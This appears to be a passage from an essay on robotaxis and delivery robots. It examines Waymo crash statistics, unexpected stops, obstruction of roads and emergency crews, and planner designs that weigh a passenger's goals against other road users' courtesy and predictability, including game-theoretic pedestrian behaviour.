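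The cars are also meeting a wider range of situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company was in 15 US cities by August and that its vehicles still encountered situations they were not prepared for. One problem from the 2023 footage has returned in a more serious form. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An officer who sees a car stop for a hand signal will turn to the next lane of traffic. If the car then sets off again, the officer is in much the same position as the family at the kerb, but in the middle of a junction.

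### Are robotaxis hit from behind because they brake unexpectedly?

If automated vehicles stop when people don't expect it, we would expect some drivers behind them to fail to stop in time. Crash records seem at first to support this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them (62%), another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

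The details of those 48 crashes make the braking explanation less convincing:

- In 24, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light.
- In 13, it was moving.
- In six, it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle.
- In four, it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger.
- In one, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped cars that included the Waymo.

So half of the crashes happened where any driver would expect a car to stop. Surprise could have contributed to many of the others, and the four at pick-ups and drop-offs resemble the case of the robotaxi outside the station, but the reports clearly hint at surprise in only a few. Understanding AI found a couple of cases of possible phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. One Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. Another began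 to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not explain why. In another crash, not one of the 48, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes because a dog had run into the road, and the car behind hit the Waymo. The braking may well have surprised the driver behind, but a good human driver might have done the same.

Older data from California show a similar pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, sorted 322 crashes that happened while a vehicle was driving itself. The largest group, at 33%, was rear-end crashes in which the vehicle in front had already stopped. That vehicle was typically an automated one waiting at a signal or stop sign, or yielding before a turn. Rear-end crashes in which the vehicle in front was slowing down made up another 11%. The larger group may include some abrupt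 stops, because "stopped" covers a car that halted a second ago as well as one that has waited at a red light for half a minute.

#### A larger share of fewer crashes

To tell whether people hit Waymos from behind unusually often, we need the number of such crashes per mile, not just their share of all Waymo crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), estimated this rate for driverless Waymos and compared it with the rate for human drivers on non-freeway roads in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

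The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park, while people report far less. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that around half of all crashes go unreported. The three researchers therefore read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They included doubtful cases, which counts against the automated vehicles. Of 736 crashes involving various companies' vehicles, they kept 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

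Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million miles, so this came to 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 0.26 times per million miles, 40% lower than the 0.43 for human drivers.

These rates are compatible with a high share of rear impacts. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and someone hits them from behind in 20 of those crashes. Applying the two reductions gives the figures for Waymo's cars over the same distance.

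| | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 100 | 32 |
| Hit from behind | 20 | 12 |
| All other crashes | 80 | 20 |
| Share hit from behind | 20% | 37.5% |

The number of rear impacts falls from 20 to 12, but their share almost doubles because the other crashes fall faster, from 80 to 20. The actual data follow the same pattern, with crashes of this kind making up 11% of the human total and 20% of Waymo's.

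The contrast is sharpest in rear-end crashes between two vehicles. When both drivers are human, each crash has one driver in front and one behind, so the two roles are equally common. Had Waymo's cars matched the human rates, they would have been hit from behind about 22 times and hit the vehicle ahead about 22 times. They were hit 13 times and hit another vehicle only twice. Most of the rear-end crashes in Waymo's reports involve people driving into Waymos, largely because Waymos so rarely drive into anyone else.

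#### What the crash rates leave open

The 40% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 crashes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% below the human drivers' rate to 3% above it, so these data don't rule out no difference. The overall reduction of 68% is much more certain.

Even a precise rate would be weak evidence about surprise. Suppose unexpected braking caused five of the 13 crashes. Waymo's rate would still be 40% lower than the human one, but without those five it would have been about 63% lower. A low rate shows only that surprise does not outweigh the other factors in rear impacts, such as how smoothly the cars usually brake and how fast the surrounding traffic moves, so surprise could still be common.

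Differences in where the cars drive also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, although the speed limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. On slow streets, a bump from behind is less likely to be serious enough to report, which would make Waymo's record look better. But city streets also have more lights and junctions, so cars have more chances to be hit while stopping. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not separate these effects.

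The reporting threshold also excludes many of the crashes that would be most informative. A car that stops unexpectedly at 10 mph is likely to get a dented bumper. Across all the companies, 262 of the 736 crashes were front-to-rear, and the researchers set aside 209 of these as too minor to report. This was right for a comparison with human drivers, whose minor bumps mostly go unrecorded, but it leaves out the kind of crash that an odd stop in slow traffic would tend to cause. The data also don't include drivers who are startled but brake in time.

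To test the claim properly, researchers would need to record how automated and human-driven vehicles brake in similar places, and estimate what the driver behind could have foreseen each time. Waymo's surprise measures could provide those estimates. If its cars braked unexpectedly more often than human drivers do, and this led to more collisions or near misses, the popular explanation would have some support.

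#### A study that compares crashes with crashes

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched each of 548 crashes involving automated vehicles in California with five crashes involving human drivers to find which features distinguished the two groups. The matched crashes happened at the same or similar locations, with controls for day of the week and time of day. After adjusting for weather, movement and other factors, the odds that a crash was a rear-end crash rather than any other type were less than half as high for automated vehicles (odds ratio 0.457).

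They interpret this as a lower risk, but the design can't establish that because it doesn't include miles driven. In the example above, the odds that a crash was a hit from behind are 12 to 20 for Waymo and 20 to 80 for human drivers, which gives an odds ratio of 2.4. Waymo looks more than twice as bad on this measure, even though it gets hit 40% less often per mile. The measure can also make a fleet look better than it is. If a fleet started having many more collisions at junctions, its odds ratio for rear-end crashes would fall even if it had as many rear-end crashes as before.

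The IIHS data show no comparable gap. Rear-end crashes of all kinds made up 30% of Waymo's crashes and 31% of the human drivers', although two-vehicle crashes in which the car was hit from behind made up a larger share of Waymo's crashes. The two studies may disagree because their samples are very different. Abdel-Aty and Ding included several companies and vehicles with test drivers aboard, matched crashes by location, and did not try to exclude crashes too minor for a person to report. Neither result directly measures how often drivers fail to anticipate a stop.

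Two of their other findings are more useful here. They counted 252 crashes in which a human-driven vehicle hit an automated one from behind. In 36% of these, a person was driving the automated vehicle, so the software's braking didn't cause those crashes. They also found that the odds of turning just before the crash were about twice as high for automated vehicles. They suggest several reasons, including limits in what the sensors can detect and a slow start at junctions. A slow start would fit what Brown saw at four-way stops, but we can't tell the two reasons apart from crash reports.

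### Blocked roads and delayed crews

Many of the harms from unexpected stops involve no collision. Suppose a robotaxi halts for two minutes on a one-lane street that carries 600 vehicles an hour, and nobody can get past. Twenty vehicles arrive behind it and wait about a minute each on average, not counting the time the queue takes to clear. The stop takes up 20 minutes of other people's time in total, none of which appears in crash figures.

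In early March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its service area because of construction, braked hard, and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. According to a passenger's account reported by Understanding AI, the car stayed there for 45 minutes until it could be towed, leaving the passenger stuck and forcing several cars to swerve around it. Nobody crashed, so the incident would not appear in any of the comparisons above.

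In an earlier case that ended much worse, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it safely. After more than two minutes, a fifth tried to pass and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. The crash does not count as a rear impact because nobody hit the Waymo, but it is a clear example of a stop that other drivers had no reason to expect. Drivers joining a freeway are looking over their shoulders for a gap in fast-moving traffic, not for a stationary car just beyond the ramp.

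Understanding AI also describes a Waymo that was hit while stopped in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggested thinking about responsibility in such cases by asking either whether the stop was lawful or "would a taxi stop here?" The second question is about what other drivers could have predicted, and on many San Francisco streets the answer would be yes.

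Robotaxi fleets create a problem that individual drivers don't, because many cars run the same software and can fail together. At the start of April 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across Wuhan, China, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Drivers can usually get around one stalled car, and a city has enough tow trucks for a few, but drivers and tow crews can do much less when cars stall on dozens of streets at once, since the next street may be blocked too. Outsiders know little about how such events unfold in China, where the government does not publish crash data.

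During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymos appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the episode exposes a weakness in the engineering standard that classifies automated vehicles. The standard uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue a trip. Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum requirement to that definition, so that not just any stop would qualify. A stop in the middle of an intersection may keep the risk to the passenger low for the moment, but everyone else has to find a way around the vehicle.

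Emergency crews have the least time to adjust when a vehicle does something unexpected. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, even though Waymo's data show far fewer serious injury crashes. City agencies, regulators and emergency responders were still struggling with these problems in June. Ambulance drivers rely on other cars to pull over for a siren. If a car stops in the lane instead, a patient may wait longer for treatment, and any resulting harm will be recorded in a medical record, if at all.

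People who work behind a row of cones on a road have an even firmer expectation that no car will come through it. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 in which Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes. The company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more of its vehicles entered coned-off lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Making the software halt less often would not have helped, because these cars kept moving into places where everyone expected them not to go.

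These incidents don't show that robotaxis obstruct traffic more than human drivers do. Human drivers also break down, double-park and drive into roadworks, but journalists seldom write about it. A fair comparison would need to measure how many minutes each kind of vehicle blocks a lane per million miles, and how many people it holds up. IIHS could compare crashes only because Waymo publishes its mileage and federal rules require crash reports. IIHS researchers had no similar record of blocked lanes.

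### People who step aside

The effect on pedestrians is even harder to record, because it consists of small hesitations. Someone who can't tell whether a turning car has detected them may wait at the kerb until it has gone. Nobody would report this, and the car's log may show a smooth turn with no conflict. A trip may therefore look smooth either because the vehicle behaved as people expected or because people were unsure and kept out of its way.

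Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti filmed delivery robots on ordinary streets for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024). The people around the robots had not ordered anything and were busy with their own affairs. Much research on robots in public concentrates on people who deliberately engage with them, but most people in this study responded only briefly or virtually ignored them. The robots got through largely because people adjusted what they were doing to make room, as they would for any other obstacle.

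Each adjustment is slight, like those people make for prams and delivery trolleys, and the adjustments suggest that the robots were not very alarming. But the person who steps aside gets nothing from the delivery, and stepping aside is harder for some people than others. A wheelchair user on a narrow pavement may have nowhere to go, and a blind pedestrian may not know which side the robot will pass on. If the robot held a steady line and signalled early which side it would take, people would still have to make some room, but they would have less to work out. The operator has little reason to notice the difference, since the parcel arrives on time either way.

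## How can a planner weigh the user's goal against others' expectations?

When people step aside for a delivery robot, the parcel arrives sooner. The robot's planner, the software that chooses its movements, may ignore this. But a planner that can predict people's reactions can also use them to serve its user, and roboticists have built car planners that do this.

### Using other drivers' reactions

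Earlier planners predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. In Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues' *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), the researchers argue that this makes a car defensive and hard to read, because other drivers also respond to what the car does. For each plan it considers, their planner predicts how the human driver would respond, then scores the outcome by the car's own reward:

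car's plan = the plan u that maximises R_car(u, human's best response to u)

The car commits to a plan and the human reacts, which game theorists call a leader–follower game. The human's best response is whatever maximises the human's reward. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh explains that this reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the lane. The researchers estimate the weights from driving in a simulator, by finding the reward that would explain how people drove.

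The planner found ways to influence human drivers, though nobody had programmed the car to do so. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, and blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. The influence could also be courteous, as when the car backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" what a human driver does.

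Sadigh's defence is that people do the same. A driver who wants to change lanes nudges towards the next lane, and the cars there slow down. A car that never planned on other drivers making room could hardly join a busy motorway. But if the car's reward covers only its passenger's time and safety, forcing the driver behind to brake doesn't lower that reward as long as nobody crashes.

The 2018 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, also has the car probe other drivers to find out how attentive or aggressive they are. The car earns reward for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver as well as for reaching its goal. It might inch into a junction to see whether the other driver lets it through. This gives the car useful information, but the other driver has to interpret a movement made partly to test them.

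The original study of the planner had eight participants, who watched the road from above in a simulator. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, gave a slightly modified version a harder test by putting 20 drivers, in pairs, into a virtual-reality motorway merge. The researchers told the drivers that they would only meet each other, but each person drove half of their 40 trials against the software.

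The software did reasonably well by the usual measures. It collided with human drivers in about 3% of trials, compared with 1% when both drivers were human (11 collisions against three). This difference was not statistically significant, though with so few collisions the test could easily have missed a real difference. The drivers' experience differed more clearly. They looked significantly longer at the other car when software was driving it, and they felt safe less often by the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and one described "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour" in the automated ones.

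Some of this may be specific to the experiment. The simulator had no mirrors, the researchers had to retune the planner's reward, and asking about colours in a questionnaire can prompt people to remember differences. But the missing mirrors can't easily explain the extra looking, because they were also missing when two people met. A more likely explanation is that the planner had a detailed model of how drivers would respond, but no reward for moving in a way they could predict.

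### Charging the car for inconvenience

Dragan, who worked on the 2016 planner as well as on legible robot motion, helped to develop one remedy. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, added a courtesy term to the car's objective, which penalises the extra cost that the car imposes on another driver:

total cost = car's own cost + w × courtesy term

courtesy term = max(0, human's cost under the car's plan − human's cost in the baseline)

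The weight w is zero for a selfish car and rises with courtesy. Subtracting a baseline matters because the human may be stuck in a jam that the car didn't cause. Because of the "max", the car gets no credit for leaving the human better off than in the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this by citing evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

They tried three baselines:

- The car is not on the road at all.
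- The car is there only to help, and moves in whatever way suits the human best.
- The car carries on with what it was doing, for example by holding its speed.

In a simple lane change, all three give the same answer, because the human would have driven on undisturbed. They differ when a human wants to turn right into the path of a car approaching from the left. Suppose turning at once carries a penalty of 1 for the human, and waiting for the car to pass carries a penalty of 4. These penalties are invented, but the last column gives the results of the researchers' simulation.

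| Baseline | Human's cost in the baseline | Courtesy term if the car goes first | What the courteous car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 1 | 3 | Gave way |
| Car helping | 1 | 3 | Gave way |
| Car carrying on | 4 | 0 | Went first |

The choice of baseline therefore determines who has a claim on whom before anyone sets a weight. Comparing with a car that carries on seems fair here, since the passenger has a claim to the road too. But for a robotaxi that has already stopped in a traffic lane, carrying on means staying put, so it could block the lane indefinitely without penalty. If the baseline is an absent car, the penalty grows with every second the taxi stays there. None of the three baselines is what the human expected the car to do, so a courteous car can still surprise people.

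In the simulated lane changes, a selfish car cut in with a small gap, forcing the human to brake. As the researchers raised w, the gap widened until the human could keep a steady speed. When both cars started out slightly faster, the courteous car dropped back and merged behind the human instead. In left turns, the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction for an oncoming driver, while the selfish car turned immediately and made the driver brake.

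A very high weight on courtesy produced odder behavior. The courteous car was stuck behind an obstruction and needed the oncoming lane to get past. A human driver was approaching in that lane, and a driverless car waited behind. The courteous car reversed to block the driverless car from getting in the human's way. Few people would predict this maneuver, though it is courteous to the human driver, and Sun and colleagues concede that it may not be practical on real roads.

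They also asked whether human drivers are courteous in this sense. They estimated two cost functions from 100 lane changes on a Californian freeway, one with the courtesy term and one without. On another 53 lane changes, the function with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones. This is only one manoeuvre on one road, but it suggests that some courtesy makes a car drive more like a person. The researchers hesitate to give courtesy the same weight people do, however, because we may not want cars to drive as people do. They suggest that designers might choose more courtesy than people show, particularly when the car has no passengers.

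### Mixing two drivers' rewards

The courtesy term counts only harm. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use a measure from social psychology that counts benefits as well. Social value orientation is an angle, φ, that describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

| Orientation | Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward |
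|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |

Dividing by cos φ leaves own reward + tan φ × other's reward, which ranks the options in the same order for any angle between −90° and 90°. The angle is thus another way to write the weight on the other person's reward. At 45° the other person counts as much as oneself, and a weight of 0.8 corresponds to about 39°.

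Schwarting and colleagues first use the angle to predict how people will drive. Their software tries different angles for a nearby driver, works out the path each would produce, and keeps the angle that best fits what the driver has done so far. It assumes that each driver's plan is the best reply to the other's, so neither leads. The researchers tested this on 92 merges recorded on a Los Angeles freeway.

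| How the model treats drivers | Squared error in position, relative to the simplest model |
|---|---|
| Others are obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers react to each other but are all egoistic | 0.947 |
| Each has the fixed angle that fits best | 0.821 |
| Each has an angle that the software keeps updating | 0.753 |

Modelling drivers as reacting to each other removes only 5% of the error. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that they care, to varying degrees, about how the other fares. The researchers describe one driver who at first left no room, dropped back a few seconds later to let a car in, and then closed the gap. The headline 25% reduction is in squared error, so the typical miss in metres shrinks by less, about 13%. A good fit doesn't prove that the angle captures a motive, because a driver who drops back while reading a text message would also look generous.

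A designer can also give the car its own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable, or one that changes with the situation, since they found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane. They define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably to others. But a car can give weight to another driver's reward and still be unpredictable, like the taxi that stops on a clear road to let someone out of a side street. Their figures also measure how well software predicts people. They didn't measure how well people predict the software, which would have required putting people on the road with it, because they tested the car's own driving only in simulation.

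### Staying close to what people do

Another approach is to penalise the agent for acting unlike a person. Researchers developed it for games, where programs that learn by playing against themselves often win with moves that people struggle to understand. Programs that imitate people are easier to follow but weaker. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two aims in one objective:

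score = reward − λ × KL(agent ‖ human)

"Human" here means a policy learned from records of people's play, which gives a probability for each action in each situation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the agent's probabilities depart from it:

KL(agent ‖ human) = sum over actions of agent's probability × log(agent's probability ÷ human's probability)

If the agent is certain to take one action, the penalty reduces to −log(probability that a human would take that action). This is the action's surprisal to an onlooker who expects the agent to act like a person. The penalty is therefore a predictability term based on a particular model of the observer.

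When the agent makes a single choice, the policy with the best score is

agent's probability ∝ human's probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

Suppose that in some situation at a junction, 95% of people wait and 5% go, and going is worth 2 units more to the passenger. The agent goes 8% of the time with λ at 4, 28% with λ at 1, and 74% with λ at 0.5. It never takes an action that people never take, however much the user would gain.

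Jacob and colleagues tested the objective in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game that mixes cooperation with competition, using a version without messages between players. With λ at 0.1, the program matched human moves about as often as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a program with no penalty and also predicted human moves better. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 people in which two agents trained along these lines ranked first and third.

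Diplomacy is a favourable case for human-like behaviour, which hardly seems to interfere with the agent's own goal in these results. A player there needs other players' cooperation, so an agent with a good model of people does better for itself. The robotaxi outside the station, by contrast, gains its 20 seconds even if the driver behind didn't expect it to stop.

#### From board games to traffic

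When simulated cars learn to drive only among copies of themselves, nothing favors one side of the road over the other, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. In scenes not used for training, their cars had a collision rate of 9% among copies of themselves and 27% among recorded human drivers. Some of that gap arises because recorded drivers can't react to avoid a collision. But a penalty for departing from human driving, based on just 30 minutes of data, cut the collision rate among recorded drivers to 15%. At one setting of the penalty, the cars also followed paths 60% closer to human ones and reached their destinations only about 1% less often.

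*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a far larger scale, with about 63 years of simulated driving. The cars earned a point for reaching their destination and lost one for hitting something or leaving the road. Among recorded human traffic, cars trained without the penalty based on human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. That fell to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data and 0.6% with three hours. Cars trained with human data also left longer gaps, gave way at junctions and avoided cutting in.

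The penalty makes passengers' trips longer. Cars with it took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for those without it. The researchers don't regard all of the extra time as a loss, because people generally aim to arrive on time rather than as fast as possible, while a program trained to maximise discounted reward tends to rush.

An important gap in the evidence is that the recorded drivers follow fixed paths, so nothing the car does can surprise them. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether the results would carry over to real roads. Scarì's paired simulators or the virtual-reality junctions in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* could help test this.

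The direction of the penalty also matters in principle. Both driving studies used KL(human ‖ agent), which penalizes the agent for leaving out things that people do. *SPACeR* (2025), also on driving, used KL(agent ‖ human), which penalizes it for doing things that people rarely do. If half of drivers wait at a junction and half go, a car that always waits scores one bit on KL(agent ‖ human) and infinity on KL(human ‖ agent), yet its waiting is no stranger to an onlooker than what human drivers do. KL(agent ‖ human) therefore matches bystanders' surprise better, although Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty made little difference in their games.

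Neither direction fixes a mismatch between how people drive and how they expect a robotaxi to drive. If people think of robotaxis as cautious, one that rolls through a stop sign as local drivers do will startle them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's human policy also takes as input the car's destination, which the driver behind doesn't know.

### One merge, three choices

The example below shows how the most courteous action can differ from the most predictable one. A robotaxi on a slip road has three options as another car approaches in the lane the taxi needs to join. The scores are invented, and lower is better.

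| Option | Passenger's delay | Follower's inconvenience | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in at once | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Signal, then merge | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Stop at the end of the ramp | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Signalling before merging still forces the follower to slow down, but it gives them warning. Stopping at the end of the ramp lets the follower drive on, although few people expect a car to stop there.

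| Option | Delay only | Delay + 0.8 × inconvenience | Delay + 0.5 × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in at once | **0** | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Signal, then merge | 1 | 4.2 | **1.5** |
| Stop at the end of the ramp | 3 | **3.0** | 5.0 |

A planner that minimizes only delay cuts in. Adding the courtesy term makes it stop, and replacing that term with a surprise term makes it signal and merge.

Adjusting the weights would not make the two terms agree. If the planner counts delay and inconvenience, the taxi cuts in when the weight on inconvenience is below 0.6 and stops when it is above, so it never signals and merges. If the planner counts delay and surprise, the taxi signals when the weight on surprise is above 0.2, and it never stops, because stopping is both slower and more surprising than signalling. A developer who cares about both effects needs both terms. When both are included, with weights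 of 0.8 and 0.5, signalling scores 4.7, stopping 5.0 and cutting in 7.0.

The margin between signalling and stopping is so narrow that a slightly higher weight on inconvenience would change the taxi's choice. This is a concern because, according to Sun and colleagues, the trade-off between courtesy and selfishness is difficult to set. There is also the question of who should choose the weights.

### Weights, limits and rankings

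When a planner uses a weighted sum, a user's need can be great enough to outweigh the surprise to bystanders. Suppose the passenger is late for a train and the planner counts each unit of delay three times. With the surprise term weighted at 0.5, cutting in now scores 3.0 and signalling scores 3.5. The planner picks the lower score, so the taxi cuts in, even though this startles the driver behind just as much as it would if the passenger had time to spare.

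A hard limit prevents this. If the taxi may not exceed 2 for surprise or 4 for inconvenience, signalling is the only option left, however late the passenger is. But limits give the planner no reason to do better than they require, and they may rule out every action. If the developer lowers the limit on inconvenience to 3, cutting in and signalling are both too inconvenient and stopping is still too surprising, so the taxi has no permitted action even though it is still moving towards the end of the ramp.

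A planner can instead rank its aims and use each one only to break ties in the one above it. If it puts surprise first, the taxi signals, and if it puts inconvenience first, the taxi stops. But with a ranking, tiny differences at the top override everything below. If the taxi could slip into a large gap at an inconvenience of 0.1, a planner that ranks inconvenience first would still stop, because stopping has an inconvenience of 0, even if the passenger then waited ten minutes. Treating small differences as ties would help, but choosing the threshold is a lot like choosing a weight.

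#### A wrong model defeats all three

Weights, limits and rankings all rely on the same estimates of how people will react. Suppose the taxi's model of human drivers is based on a city where half of them cut in. It gives cutting in a surprise of 1, but the true figure for the driver behind is 6. With a surprise weight of 0.5, cutting in scores 0.5 and signalling scores 1.5, so the taxi cuts in, because the lower score wins. A limit of 2 on surprise also allows cutting in. Under a ranking that puts surprise first, the two options tie, and the taxi cuts in because that is quicker. With the correct estimate, all three methods would have chosen signalling.

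The 2016 planner and the courtesy term both assume that the human will respond in the best way available, but a driver who is looking at a phone won't. Scarì and colleagues note that simple models of this kind are known to misrepresent how people drive.

#### Too many people to please

Real merges involve more than one bystander. Suppose another car is behind the taxi on the ramp, and would suffer an inconvenience of 4 only if the taxi stopped. Including this car in the courtesy calculation raises the score for stopping from 3.0 to 6.2. Signalling stays at 4.2 and cutting in at 4.0, so the taxi now cuts in because that has the lowest score. Counting both drivers therefore leads to the option that is worst for the follower, which the planner also chose when it ignored courtesy.

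Sun and colleagues considered courtesy to only one driver, and say that courtesy to everyone becomes difficult on a busy road. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* likewise has each automated car consider its influence on a single human driver. Adding up everyone's inconvenience also means that 50 drivers who each lose a tenth of a unit count as much as one driver who loses five units by braking hard. Setting a separate limit on each person's inconvenience avoids this problem, but the more people there are, the more likely it is that every option breaks somebody's limit.

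#### The frozen robot

When no option seems acceptable, a cautious planner tends to stay where it is. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. Schwarting and colleagues give the example of a car waiting to turn left across heavy traffic. If it waits for every oncoming car to pass, it may never go. In their simulation, the car predicted that two egoistic drivers would not yield but that the altruistic driver behind them would, and it turned in the gap that driver left.

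To avoid freezing, a car has to predict that somebody will make room and then act on that prediction. Some of the same reasoning lets a car take advantage of people. A rule against ever making another driver slow down would prevent merges that cut people off, but it would also prevent most ordinary merges in dense traffic.

Schwarting and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and use the angle to trade off the rest. This seems sensible, because a passenger's urgency then can't justify a higher risk of a crash, while minor delays and surprises can still be traded off. The planner still needs a fallback for when the constraints rule out every other option, and people should be able to foresee it. On the ramp, the taxi could slow down early with its indicator on, which would give the drivers behind it several seconds to work out that it may have to stop.

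## Do people take advantage of predictable machines?

The objection to predictable agents is that people will force an agent to yield once they know it always does, leaving its user worse off. A car that makes room for everyone is pleasant to share a road with. But if pedestrians near a station discover that robotaxis stop for anyone who steps off the kerb, they will no longer wait for a gap, and a passenger with a train to catch will sit through one crossing after another.

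### The crosswalk game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains the problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a driver play a milder version when they reach a crossing at the same time. Each would like to go first, but both would rather wait than collide. Pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way, because they would be hurt more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

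Some invented numbers show how much depends on that last possibility. Suppose a pedestrian gains 5 by crossing first, gains nothing by waiting, and loses 1,000 if the car hits them. If p is the chance that the car fails to yield, then

value of crossing = 5 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

| Chance that the car fails to yield | Value of crossing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95 − 10 = −5.05 |
| 0.5% | 4.975 − 5 = −0.025 |
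| 0.1% | 4.995 − 1 = +3.995 |
| 0 | +5 |

The pedestrian's choice flips when the chance that the driver won't yield is 5 ÷ 1,005, or about 0.5%. The pedestrian therefore waits for a driver who yields 99 times out of 100, but crosses in front of a car that always yields. Careful drivers have an advantage in this game because pedestrians can't easily tell them from careless ones.

The result depends on what pedestrians believe. Someone who doesn't recognise a robotaxi, or doesn't trust it, will keep waiting. Millard-Ball also assumes that the car has enough room to brake, so the argument doesn't apply to jumping out in front of a car going too fast to stop.

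UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as saying that the ride would feel to a passenger "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in one of the futures he foresees, people go back to driving themselves because automated cars are too slow. Pedestrians would lose too, since the cars that yield to them would disappear.

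### Do pedestrians behave this way?

*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) tested a similar choice in virtual reality. The researchers asked 36 people to deliver pizzas across a street where the traffic left a gap of about three seconds. Participants could cross in front of the next vehicle or wait until all the traffic had passed. The researchers told them beforehand that automated vehicles would always stop and that human drivers might not. From 860 trials, the researchers estimated a 73% chance of crossing in front of an automated vehicle and a 26% chance in front of a human driver.

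Participants could also gesture to ask human drivers to stop, and half of the drivers did. In trials with a similar risk of a crash, the chance of crossing was 71% in front of automated vehicles and 72% in front of human drivers. This comparison leaves out people who crossed in front of a human driver without asking, so it is less exact than it looks. But it fits the crosswalk game, in which people respond to the chance that a car will yield, regardless of who is driving.

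The experiment shows what people do in a game once they believe that a car will always stop, but not whether pedestrians on real streets believe this. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* describes a study of 67 encounters with a car that seemed to be driving itself. Pedestrians generally treated it like any other car unless it did something reckless, such as braking late. They may have had too little experience with such cars to try anything else.

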